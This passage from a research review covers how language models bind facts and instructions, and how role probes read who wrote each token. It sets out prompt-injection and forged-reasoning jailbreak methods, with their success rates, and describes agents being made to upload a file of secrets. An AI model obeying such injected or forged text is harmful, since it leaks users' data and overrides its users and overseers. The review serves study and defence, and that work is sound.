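"Pie" is also the donor's own answer, so a model that says "pie" might have received the finished answer instead of a pointer. To test this, the researchers changed the donor so that Ann loves cod, which appears nowhere in the original prompt. The same patch no longer produced the donor's answer. A patch one layer later did produce "cod", so the model can name a food that isn't in its prompt. The activations at the earlier layer must therefore have held a pointer, which had no target in the original prompt.

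The nine models in the study came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had between 2 and 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten. Positional retrieval controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many of the model's other answers came from groups near the right position. Lexical retrieval helped most when the answer was the last item in its group, and reflexive retrieval helped most when it was the first, as the direction of attention would suggest.

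Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for how strongly the model favours the item in group *i*:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*ₚ · *N*(*i*; *P*, σ²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *L*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *R*]

*P*, *L* and *R* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive signals each support a single group. The positional signal, *N*, is a bell curve around *P*, and its width σ depends on the place in the list and is larger in the middle. The weights *w*ₗ and *w*ᵣ also vary with the place. On patched runs of Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is perfect. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). The older account, in which models retrieve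 by position alone, works for two or three pairs but predicts very poorly on long lists.

With about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the groups, Gemma-2-2B relied less on lexical retrieval, and the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses another method and finds separate subspaces for order and name in the query and key vectors that attention compares, which supports the distinction between the two.

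### Choosing an option before naming its letter

A model answering a multiple-choice question also has to tie each letter to the text of its option. Feng and Steinhardt found that shared tags don't explain this case. They gave Tulu-13B two options for classifying a film review, "Negative" and "Positive", with a letter in front of each. Then they ran a second prompt with the letters exchanged, and copied over only the activations for the end of each option's text and the space after it. The options had the same words and order in both prompts, so the copied activations should have held the same item and the same tag. Yet the copy almost completely switched the letters that the model gave. The option's activations must already have included its letter, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

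Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied when this link takes effect in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B with four-option science questions from a school-level test. Right after the last option, a probe could already be used to identify the correct one. But a probe at that point can't separate "the second option" from "the letter B", since the two always go together.

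To separate the correct option's position from its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in order, and applied the same probes without retraining. After the last option, the probe still identified the position of the correct text but failed to predict the new letter. Just before the answer, the probe predicted the letter but not the position. The model thus seems to choose an option first and find its letter later.

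Patching supports this account but also complicates it. Wong and colleagues took the part of the activations that the probe reads and copied it from one prompt into another. This had almost no effect right after the last option, but a large effect at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. A probe's success at the earlier point therefore doesn't show that the model takes its answer from there.

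Another edit, this time to the options themselves, did work. The researchers took a prompt in which the correct option had swapped letters with another, and changed the activations after each option along the single direction their probe uses to separate correct from incorrect. When they marked the option that now had the original letter as correct, Llama's preference moved 87% of the way back to that letter, and Qwen's 45%. When they matched the options by text instead of by letter, the preference hardly moved. We would expect these results if the model marks an option as correct and then looks up the letter beside it. The evidence comes from two small models and one question format.

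### Reading the facts while the replies are wrong

If the links are in the activations, a tool could read them without asking the model anything. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built one for Tulu-2-13B. Each text describes two people and gives each a country, a job and a favourite food. Probes first identify the names, countries, jobs and foods from the activations at each token. The tool then scores how strongly each country, job or food is tied to each name, and assigns each one to the name with the higher score.

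To find that measure, the researchers took two pairs and moved their tags to a midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then pushed the activations for a name in direction *x* and those for its country in direction *y*, with opposite pushes for the other pair. *F*(*x*, *y*) is the average probability of the right answers, which is 0.5 when there is no link. If *x* and *y* together raise *F*, they work as a matching pair of tags. The matrix of second derivatives,

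*H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x* ∂*y*,

covers all directions at once. The 50 strongest of its 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the links between people, and the tool computes its scores within those 50.

Feng and colleagues then preceded each text with a short instruction that made the model answer wrongly. The table gives the share of texts for which all six facts were correct, first in the model's replies and then in the probes' output.

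| Text | Replies, no injection | Replies, injection | Probes, no injection | Probes, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 7% | 97% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 4% | 55% | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 40% | 6% | 26% | 24% |

The injection made the model's replies much less accurate but did not change the probes' readings. On the template sentences, a score that gives credit for partly correct sets of facts fell from 1.00 to 0.49, so the model still gave some right answers about the typical text. The probes are much less accurate on stories and in Spanish than on the simple sentences they were trained on. With three people, the measure did not clearly separate the second from the third.

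The result places the failure somewhere after the model has linked the facts. This offers limited reassurance about prompt injection, because a model that obeys an order to give false answers must represent the true ones to avoid them. Correct facts inside the model are therefore expected whether or not it follows the order. The probes detect who lives where, but they can't show whether the model treats the injected line as an instruction or which questions it applies that line to. The links themselves can also be wrong. In a test with gender stereotypes about jobs, the probes showed less bias than the replies but still some, so the bias had already affected how the model linked people to their gender.

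### From facts to instructions

Suppose a user writes "Translate passage A. Summarise passage B.", pastes both passages, and ends with "Result for passage A:". The model should translate passage A. Nobody has reported running this illustrative example, but each account implies a clear prediction about it.

If instructions carry binding IDs, "translate" and the label A share one binding ID, and "summarise" and the label B share another. Swapping the binding IDs on the two verbs should make the model summarise passage A and translate passage B. Swapping those on the labels as well should restore the original behaviour, and changing only the position IDs should have little effect.

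An experimenter could separate positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval by copying the last token's activations from other prompts (donors) into the original prompt, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. With only two tasks, a single donor can't produce a different answer for each of the three mechanisms, but three donors can each isolate one mechanism. The table shows what the model should do with passage A in the original prompt after each patch.

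| Donor prompt | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise B, translate A; result for A | **summarise** | translate | translate |
| Translate B, summarise A; result for B | translate | **summarise** | translate |
| Summarise A, translate B; result for A | translate | translate | **summarise** |

In the first donor, for example, the request about A comes second, so a model that carries over only its position will pick the second task in the original prompt, which is to summarise. The wording should matter too. In "translate passage A", the verb comes before the label and can't draw information from it, so the results on word order suggest that the model would rely on reflexive retrieval. "For passage A, translate" should shift it towards lexical retrieval. If instructions work like multiple-choice answers, patches just before the reply should have more effect than patches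 at the end of the passages.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a model ties an instruction to the text it covers in any of these ways. Extending the findings from entities to instructions is a reasonable inference, because the tags carry over between quite different tasks and a transformer has the same attention machinery for both. But an instruction differs from a fact about Alice in ways that could matter. An instruction may cover thousands of tokens, and the model has to keep applying that instruction through a long reply, whereas the experiments test a single word of output.

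The closest work covers only parts of the problem. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many task assignments a model could hold before its recall fell halfway to chance. Each prompt listed several entities with a one-word task for each, followed by distracting text, and then asked for one entity's task. Among 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters, the limit ranged from 3 to at least 24. The median was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. OLMo-2-7B had a limit of 16 both before and after instruction training, so learning to follow instructions didn't measurably improve this kind of memory. The models only had to name the task, not carry it out.

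*Test, then Route* (2026) patches the last token to find how models handle if-then rules in a prompt. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches the words of an instruction to find the layer where it takes effect. Neither paper examines which passage the instruction is tied to.

A user may also change their mind and ask for a summary of passage A after all, which would require the model to replace one link with another. Studies of objects that move between boxes suggest this is a separate problem. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-70B doesn't consistently keep the contents of all the boxes in the last token's residual stream. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces how a model handles a swap, but only a single swap between boxes that each hold a one-token object.

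If the inference holds, some errors of scope could occur without an attacker. Given separate instructions for 20 passages, a model could apply the one for passage 10 to passage 9 or 11, because the positional signal is blurred there. Tags also can't settle whether a model should follow an instruction, which matters for prompt injection. A model could correctly tie Priya's "Send" to the figures and to Tom, and the user's request for a summary to the whole email, and still send the figures. The tags in these experiments record which items belong together but not which have authority. Position may also serve as a cue to which text has system authority, but the order of facts in a list doesn't show whose instructions take priority.

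## Probes that read the role of each token from activations

Even if a model links Priya's request to the right figures and recipient, it still has to track who wrote the request. Ye and colleagues tried to read this from each token's activations. In the open models they tested, the activations depended more on how a passage was written than on the tags around it.

### Separating the tag from the style

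A probe trained on ordinary chats may learn to detect each role's writing style instead of its tag. Users often write short requests, while a model's reasoning tends to be clipped and to refer to the user in the third person. A probe that relies on style would be useless for studying prompt injection, where the style of the text doesn't match its tag.

Ye and colleagues therefore used text that belongs to no role. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two large collections of web text. For each model, they made five copies of every passage and put one inside each of the model's own tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. This gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. All five copies of a passage have the same words, so a probe can tell them apart only by the effect of the tags.

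The probes could still have used position to identify the role. In many models, reasoning precedes the answer in the assistant's turn, so a probe could recognise assistant text by its distance from the start of the reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler in the reasoning block before each assistant copy and matching filler at the start of the other copies. They trained the probes only on the passages, leaving out the filler and the tags.

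For each layer, they then fitted a multinomial logistic regression. If *h*ₜ is the residual-stream vector of token *t*, the probability that the probe gives to role *r* is

P(*r* | *h*ₜ) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h*ₜ + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h*ₜ + *b*ₛ)

where *w* and *b* are learned weights and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability for the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score, which the paper calls CoTness, after "chain of thought". The user, assistant, tool and system scores (Userness, Assistantness and so on) work the same way. A token's scores add up to 100%, and the main results average them over many tokens at a middle layer.

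### One conversation, three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues first tested the probes on a two-turn chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. They ran the chat with its correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside a single pair of user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text scored as its original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
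|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |

With correct tags, the probes worked on real dialogue even though they had seen only web text in training. User and assistant tokens had average reasoning scores of 3% and 5%. Removing the tags barely changed the scores, although the probes had learned only to detect tags. When everything was put in user tags, as when an attacker types imitation reasoning into a chat, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

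Ye and colleagues conclude that the tag and the style both contribute to the same internal signal, and that the style contributes more. Training on text where the two nearly always agree could plausibly produce this result. The model can learn very fine cues, such as whether a word has a space before it. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a sentence. The token without the space strongly raised the reasoning score, but the one with the space did not.

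### User-style text in tool output

One chat with one model could be a special case, so the researchers repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text would be in that model's style. They wrapped each whole conversation in tool tags. If the tags determined the scores, the user's messages would score 0% as user text and 100% as tool output.

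| Model | User score, user tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points. Text in the assistant's style was at least as resistant to the change, and still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text inside tool tags. The pattern held across layers, so the tag did not override the style in later layers.

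A linear probe can detect the tags' effect on neutral text, and the tags slightly shift the scores of styled text. But a sentence that sounds strongly like a user keeps most of its user score wherever it appears. If this holds for short passages, Priya's "Send the revised figures to Tom before noon" could score as a user's request even inside tool output.

This test relabelled whole conversations, so short passages may behave differently. Ye and colleagues also measured commands hidden in web pages that an agent fetched, which is closer to a real attack. The probe's scores for those commands averaged 51% for user text and 33% for tool output. The wrong role still scored higher, but by a much smaller margin than in the relabelled chats.

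### Higher scores and successful attacks

The researchers designed an attack to exploit this weakness. It adds forged reasoning to a harmful request, in text that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. They tested it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Each model complied with at most 4% of the requests under ordinary conditions. Adding the forged reasoning raised the success rate to above 80% for gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% for three GPT-5 models.

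The quality of the forged argument had little effect on success. Reasons with no bearing on safety, such as what the user was wearing, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Changing the style while keeping the argument reduced success much more, with the average falling from 61% to 10% when another model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose.

In gpt-oss-20b, the forged text had an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the model's real reasoning (68%), although it was inside user tags. Milder rewrites lowered both the score and the success rate by smaller amounts:

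| Change to the forged text | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| One typical two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped syntax made into normal sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

The paper labels these as results for gpt-oss-20b, but the first and last success rates equal the averages over six models, and elsewhere it reports a rate above 80% for this model. The order of the rows is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

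Ye and colleagues then pooled the original and rewritten forgeries, 626 attempts in all, and sorted them by reasoning score. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. The pooled data add less to the rewriting experiment than this range suggests, because half of the attempts were rewrites, which had both low scores and low success. The rewriting may also have changed other things that affect success. One of the paper's authors, commenting online as charlescye, acknowledged that the score does not predict success well among forgeries of the same style.

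A second experiment, on ordinary injections, controls for wording much better. Every attempt used the same command, which told an agent based on gpt-oss-20b to upload a file of secrets. Only the text around the command, called the frame, changed. Some of the 212 frames stated in plain words that the command came from a user or a tool, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some contained no information about roles. The researchers measured the user score on the command alone, so the words of the frame did not count towards it.

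Simply stating a role changed the score. Only 24% of the frames in the set attributed the command to a user, but all of those in the top 5% by user score did. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 2% in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

The frames could have worked for some other reason, for instance because a claim to be the user is persuasive in itself. Ye and colleagues checked this with a logistic regression for the probability *p* that an attack succeeds:

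log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.16 + 6.01 *U* + 0.84 [frame names a user] − 0.64 [frame names a tool]

*U* is the user score on a scale from 0 to 1, and each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. For frames that name a user, the formula predicts a success rate of about 33% at a user score of 0.1 and 84% at 0.5, so the score carries information beyond the role that the frame names. This is a correlation across frames, and whether the perceived role causes the obedience is in dispute, partly because attempts to steer the perceived role have given mixed results.

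Gupta and Tembey (2026), two researchers at a security company, found a similar association in other models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, they adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and measured the system score of untrusted text instead of the user score. They compared attacks with 1,000 harmless documents. For Qwen, the score separated successful attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.82, but the AUROC for unsuccessful attacks was only 0.63. For Gemma, the figures were 0.80 and 0.76, so the score is of little use for predicting which attacks will work on that model. The successful attacks may also have differed from the others in wording or length, a possibility that Ye and colleagues ruled out by using a fixed command.

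### System text and position

Position seems to be the strongest cue for the system role. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, with correct tags, 100 tokens into the text. Untagged text at the beginning had system scores close to 100%, and the scores fell almost steadily after that. The real system prompt averaged about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Even when the system prompt came first, its score dropped quickly as it went on.

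System text always comes first in normal use, so training does little to teach the model to separate the tag from the position. This might explain why models tend to follow long system prompts less reliably towards the end, and could also help explain the inconsistent rankings in *Control Illusion*. On 160 prompts from that work, each with a conflict between system and user text, the ratio of the system score to the user score predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. That is a moderate success for a probe that wasn't trained on conflicts, but it comes from one model with its own rules for system prompts.

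### How far to trust the scores

The probes were trained on neutral web text, but the main experiments apply them to text with a strong style, so a score may not mean the same thing in both cases. The probes' scores must also add up to 100% across the roles they were trained on, with no option for "none of these", so untagged text gets a role whether or not the model has assigned one.

Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations. This check shows that the probe's scores carry over to dialogue, but it can't show that they measure only the effect of the tag. In a correctly tagged conversation, the style of the text matches its tag, so a probe that responds to both will pass more easily than one that responds to the tag alone.

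A probe can mistake a token's style for its tag if the model represents the two in overlapping but different ways. Suppose user tags shift an activation by (1, 1), tool tags shift it by (−1, −1), and a user's style shifts it by (3, 0). A probe trained on neutral text could add the two numbers and label positive totals "user". User-style text in tool tags would then be at (2, −1), which totals 1, so the probe would label it "user". But the style doesn't change the second number, so later layers could still use it to identify the tool tag.

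The experiments do not rule this out. A footnote in the paper limits its claim of a shared feature to "overlapping linear projections", which is weaker than its statement that the role boundary does not exist inside the model. A probe trained on user-style text in both user and tool tags could test for the missing record directly. Reading a role from activations also doesn't show where the model uses it. For example, *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) finds that in Qwen-2.5-7B the role is readable before edits along its direction have much effect on which tool the model chooses.

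The results also depend on which models were tested. All four in the main comparison have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues report that user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tried, but that reasoning often was not. The clearest result, with reasoning scores around 85%, comes from gpt-oss-20b, where all the roles separate unusually well.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea on newer and larger models without using their activations. They gave each model a conversation and asked whether a particular snippet came from a tool result. In one condition, a single message contained the text of several real messages from different roles, so its content was misleading. In another, the messages contained random web text with imitation role tags added, so only the apparent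 structure was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by the content, but it was fooled by the imitation tags. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

So style does not outweigh every other cue in every model. The broader claim that models infer roles from cues an attacker can write is better supported, because an attacker can type imitation tags as easily as a user-like sentence. The real tags are a reliable cue, since only the provider's software can insert them. Edelman and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that can find the true role from these tags, so the failure comes from what models learn rather than from a limit of the architecture.

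Edelman and colleagues also found a limit of the original probes. They trained new ones on artificial conversations with several messages, each filled with random tokens, and compared them with probes built like those of Ye and colleagues. Each probe had to detect successful injections that imitate a user, with false alarms on at most 1% of clean examples. The new probes separated the injections from the clean examples almost perfectly. The older design did clearly worse, even with the best of more than 100 settings. Probes trained on a single tagged passage may not learn enough about how a model handles changes of speaker, so the exact percentages in the earlier experiments deserve some caution.

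The same comparison still supports the central idea, because the new probes detect attacks through the fact that models represent successful injections as something other than tool output. When Edelman and colleagues asked models directly who had sent each part of a message, the models attributed tool text to another sender only when it came from a successful injection.

### Perceiving roles or recognising attacks

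An agent may ignore a hidden command because it recognises the text as tool output, which Ye and colleagues call role perception. It may instead recognise the text only as a familiar kind of attack, which they call attack memorisation.

They argue that current defences rely mostly on memorisation, which would explain why models that do well on fixed benchmarks still fail against adaptive attackers. The probes support this argument, because if a model's activations represent an injected command as user text, the model can't be rejecting the command for being tool output.

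Ye and colleagues also think that memorisation has a drawback. A model that learns to reject anything resembling forged reasoning will also reject some of its own reasoning, and one that learns to avoid uploads may refuse when its user asks for one. They say that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently by detecting that its style differs from their own. If so, these models still identify the source of text by its style, but with finer distinctions. This is an impression from the models' outputs, since outsiders can't probe closed models.

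A model might also resist an injection without identifying the text's role or remembering an attack. It might ignore a command because the command is irrelevant to the summary it is writing, or refuse to upload secrets because that would be harmful whoever asked. Perceived role clearly doesn't fully explain the results for gpt-oss-120b, where user-style text keeps a user score of 85% inside tool tags but ordinary injections succeed at most 2% of the time. Memorisation or judgement about the request could account for that gap.

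The case for memorisation would weaken if a model reliably refused unfamiliar commands in tool output but carried out the same commands when its user gave them. The fairest test would use harmless tasks, worded as a user would word them, so that the model couldn't use danger or style to decide which commands to refuse. If the user score of the injected text also fell towards zero, that would be good evidence for role perception.

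Edelman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on AgentDojo's office tasks. Each model received tasks once from the user and once through tool output that imitated the tags and content of a conversation. The table shows how often each model carried them out.

| Model | Asked by the user | Injected in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
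| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |

The first three models treated the imitation almost exactly like the user's own text, which suggests that they don't perceive roles well. The last two were less likely to act on it, but they may have recognised the imitation tags rather than the true role. The test also made the attack easier by allowing any characters, some of which a real tool might filter out.

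Some evidence suggests that role tags do matter. In Chen and colleagues' test, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the same wrong claim far more often when it appeared as a user message than when it appeared as a calculator's output. But a wrong sum doesn't sound much like any particular speaker, so this result is consistent with the model relying on tags when the style is neutral. If that explanation is right, the gap should shrink when the claim is written in a distinctly user-like style.

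### Different speakers in the assistant role

A role tag also doesn't specify which character is speaking. If a user asks for a story or tells the model to play a character, the reply still has the assistant tag. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents these different speakers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a small number of more interpretable features. They compared the ordinary assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a talking dog) and with characters in stories, mostly at the tokens between the user's turn and the reply.

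The personas kept many of the assistant's features. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every persona, including the dog. Story characters shared much less with the assistant, and in the middle and later layers, features that bring out the assistant's traits made no measurable contribution in stories. Another feature was active in more than 90% of persona samples and in every requested story, but in only 8% of ordinary replies, so it seemed to mark a switch into playing a part.

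Danilov and colleagues tested the features by steering the model with them. Strengthening some of them made a persona start talking like an AI assistant, while none of 150 random directions had this effect. They found the same broad pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The study shows that the words of a prompt can change which speaker the model represents while the role tag stays the same, but it doesn't test whether a persona gives a passage more authority. Both models are small, the prompts were all emotional conversations in English, and a language model helped to label the features.

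## Whether the perceived role causes the obedience

Injected text succeeds more often when a role probe scores it as coming from a trusted source. According to Ye and colleagues, the text's style or a false claim about its source makes the model misjudge who wrote it, and the model obeys because of this mistake. But style could also change several things inside the model, with one change raising the probe's score and another producing the obedience. The score and the obedience would then rise together even though neither causes the other.

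Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, likens the probe in that case to a thermometer. It shows who has a fever, but cooling it doesn't treat the fever. If misperceived roles cause the obedience, a developer who corrects how the model represents roles should also stop the attacks. If they don't, the same correction could improve the probe scores without making the attacks any less effective.

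### An attempt to change the perceived role directly

In June 2026, Mogford repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on one consumer graphics card. The results went in the same direction as the originals, but style had a weaker effect at the layer the original paper used than at an earlier layer.

Mogford then tried to separate the two explanations by steering the model, which leaves the text unchanged. Editing the text can't separate them, because a change of style may affect both the score and whatever else drives the obedience. Mogford paired each of 16 harmful requests with two versions of forged reasoning, one in the model's own reasoning style and one reworded in ordinary language. During each run, Mogford pushed the activations along the probe's reasoning direction. A language model judged whether each reply was harmful, and Mogford agreed with it on all 20 replies checked by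 hand.

The steering changed the reasoning score but not the behaviour. Even when both versions scored about 0.93, the styled forgeries succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded ones 25%. This looked like strong evidence that the score indicates obedience but does not cause it.

However, a flat result is informative only if the method can change the behaviour. To check this, Mogford needed a positive control, a direction that ought to work, and used the difference between the activations of successful forgeries and those of refused ones. Pushing the reworded forgeries towards compliance should have raised their success rate, but it fell from 25% to 19%. Pushing the styled forgeries towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. With 16 requests, these changes amount to one request and two requests respectively. Mogford withdrew the conclusion because the tests had not shown that the method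 could change the model's decision.

Patching is a stronger intervention. Mogford reran the styled forgeries but replaced the activations of the whole forged passage at layers 8, 12 and 16 with those of the reworded version. Success fell from 75% to 25%. Mogford then tested whether the part of the activations that the probe reads was responsible. That part was too small to have a visible effect, so Mogford amplified it and compared the result with that of an equally large change in random directions. The two reduced success by statistically indistinguishable amounts (*p* = 0.6). A random change as large as the full replacement also reduced success as much as the replacement itself (*p* = 1.0).

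These comparisons can't show that role is irrelevant, because 16 requests are too few to detect a moderate difference. They do show that a drop in success is poor evidence that role causes obedience, since a forged argument depends on many steps of processing and any large disturbance can break it. Transplanting the styled passage into a run that the model would otherwise refuse would be a more informative test, because random damage is much less likely to produce compliance than to prevent it.

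Mogford gives two further reasons to suspect that the score tracks obedience without reflecting its cause. The first is that about 95% of the difference between styled and reworded activations lies outside the probe's role subspace. But a rewrite changes vocabulary, rhythm and sentence structure, so most of the difference should have nothing to do with role, whether or not perceived role causes obedience. The role subspace has four of the residual stream's 2,880 dimensions, and four random dimensions would hold about 0.14% of the squared length of a typical difference. If the remaining 5% is also a share of squared length, it is about 36 times the share expected by chance. Even a small component can have a large effect if later layers respond to it.

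The other reason is that the reasoning score predicts little among forgeries that all have the same style. charlescye, the co-author who acknowledged this weakness, attributes it to a lack of variation. Forgeries in the same style may have scores too similar to predict much, just as height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. But the same pattern would appear if style drove both the score and the success, so it doesn't strongly favour either explanation.

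### The argument from a fixed command

In a reply to Mogford in the comments, Charlescye conceded that the probe's directions are downstream measurements of the perceived role, not the vector that the model acts on. Charlescye added that the team's own early steering results had looked good but proved fragile. The paper's claim that the perceived role causes the obedience could still be true even if nobody can steer the model along the probe's direction.

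For evidence, charlescye turns to the experiment in which every attack used the same command and only the surrounding frame changed. The argument has six steps:

1. The command is identical in every attempt, so its wording can't explain why some attempts succeed.
2. The frame changes the command's user score, and success rises with that score.
3. Such a correlation has three possible explanations. The perceived role causes the obedience, the obedience causes the perceived role, or something else causes both.
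4. The probe reads the command before the model starts its reply, so the obedience can't have caused the score.
5. Something else that caused both would have to vary with the real role tags when the text stays the same, respond to false declarations of a role, and influence whether the model complies.
6. Anything that meets these three conditions is the perceived role or a component of it.

Charlescye compares this design to the use of an instrumental variable, a method that economists use when they can't control a cause directly. Suppose a health service wants to know whether a vaccine prevents flu. It can't just compare people who had the vaccine with people who didn't, because careful people may be more likely to get vaccinated and also more likely to stay well. So it sends a reminder letter to a random half of the population. Among those who get the letter, 50% take the vaccine and 8%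 catch flu. Among the rest, the figures are 30% and 10%. The letter is the instrument *Z*, vaccination is the cause *X*, and flu is the outcome *Y*:

effect of *X* on *Y* = (change in *Y* due to *Z*) / (change in *X* due to *Z*) = −2 points / 20 points = −0.1

The vaccine therefore lowered the risk of flu by 10 percentage points among people who got vaccinated because of the letter. The calculation works only if the letter changes how many people get vaccinated, is sent at random, and affects flu only through vaccination. If the letter also told people to wash their hands, the estimate of the vaccine's effect would include the benefit of handwashing.

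In the injection experiment, the instrumental variable is the frame, the cause is the perceived role, and the outcome is whether the agent uploads the file. The frame clearly changes the user score, and each of the 1,000 attempts drew a frame and one of ten Wikipedia articles at random. The key assumption is that the frame affects obedience only through the perceived role, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

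Ye and colleagues' published regression predicts that a command with a user score of 0.3 will succeed 62% of the time if the frame names a user and 27% if it names a tool. The two figures would be equal if declarations worked only through the perceived role and the user score measured that role perfectly. The score is an average from one layer, so it may miss part of the perceived role, in which case declarations could still work only through that role. But the gap could also mean that declarations have a direct effect. Several of the frames with the lowest user scores present the command as a record of an earlier tool call, and a model might ignore such a command because it looks like something that has already happened, whoever wrote it.

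Steps 5 and 6 don't remove this problem, because they cover only the case where a single hidden factor affects both the score and the behaviour. A frame might instead change one feature that the probe reads and a separate one that makes the model comply, and neither feature would have to meet all three conditions.

Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. The probe is applied to the command before the model writes anything, but the model has already processed the frame and the user's task by then, so it could mark the command as something to carry out while processing it. User text and text to be obeyed usually go together in training, so a probe for the user role may partly detect instruction status. Charlescye would count this as a component of role. But a model can represent a command as coming from a web page and still treat it as something to carry out, which isn't a mistake about who is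 speaking.

Ye and colleagues report that the user score predicts success even among frames that all name a user. The declared role alone can't easily explain this, but the frames still differ in format. Economists with several instruments can test whether each gives the same estimate of an effect. Here, if plain statements and imitated chat formats both work only through the perceived role, the same change in that role should produce the same gain in success under either. The published regression doesn't make this comparison. The experiment makes a causal effect of perceived role plausible, but the instrumental-variable argument doesn't establish it.

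### Steering with a vector from matched text

In July 2026, three researchers tested the causal claim more directly with a steering experiment, using ordinary injections instead of forged reasoning. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-20b the same kind of web-page task, with two versions of the page. A declaration before the command attributed the command to a user in one version and to a tool in the other. Both declarations imitated other models' tags in plain text.

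The researchers averaged the activations of the command's tokens at layer 11 in each version, then subtracted the tool average from the user average to get a steering vector, *v*. The command has the same words in both versions, so its topic and wording cancel out. They rescaled *v* to the norm of the residual stream and added it, at various strengths, to the version that attributed the command to a tool. The user score from a role probe at layer 14 rose close to 1 when the added vector had less than half the norm of the residual stream. The agent then continued its task, and the researchers checked whether it sent the file.

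Attack success rose steadily with the strength of the vector, from almost 0% to nearly 80%. Adding the reverse vector to the version that attributed the command to a user reduced success to nearly 0%. The researchers ran 50 attempts at each strength, so an observed rate of 80% is consistent with a true rate between about 67% and 89%. They also tested a random vector as a control, with 20 attempts at each strength.

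One random vector is a limited control because different random vectors can have very different effects. While developing a defence for Microsoft that steers models away from injected commands, Russinovich (2026, *CounterSteer*) steered with random vectors of matched size and found that attack success ranged from 0% to 48%. No random vector raised success in any measured control. The fall to nearly 0% in the July experiment is therefore weaker evidence, because a random disturbance can sometimes cause such a fall. The rise to nearly 80% is much harder to explain as damage, particularly since the agent had to complete several steps to upload the file.

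### What else the vector might carry

The steered page still explicitly labeled the command as coming from a tool, yet the agent usually obeyed it. Changing the model's internal state is therefore enough to produce obedience, even without the visible word "user". This is stronger causal evidence than the correlation between scores and success.

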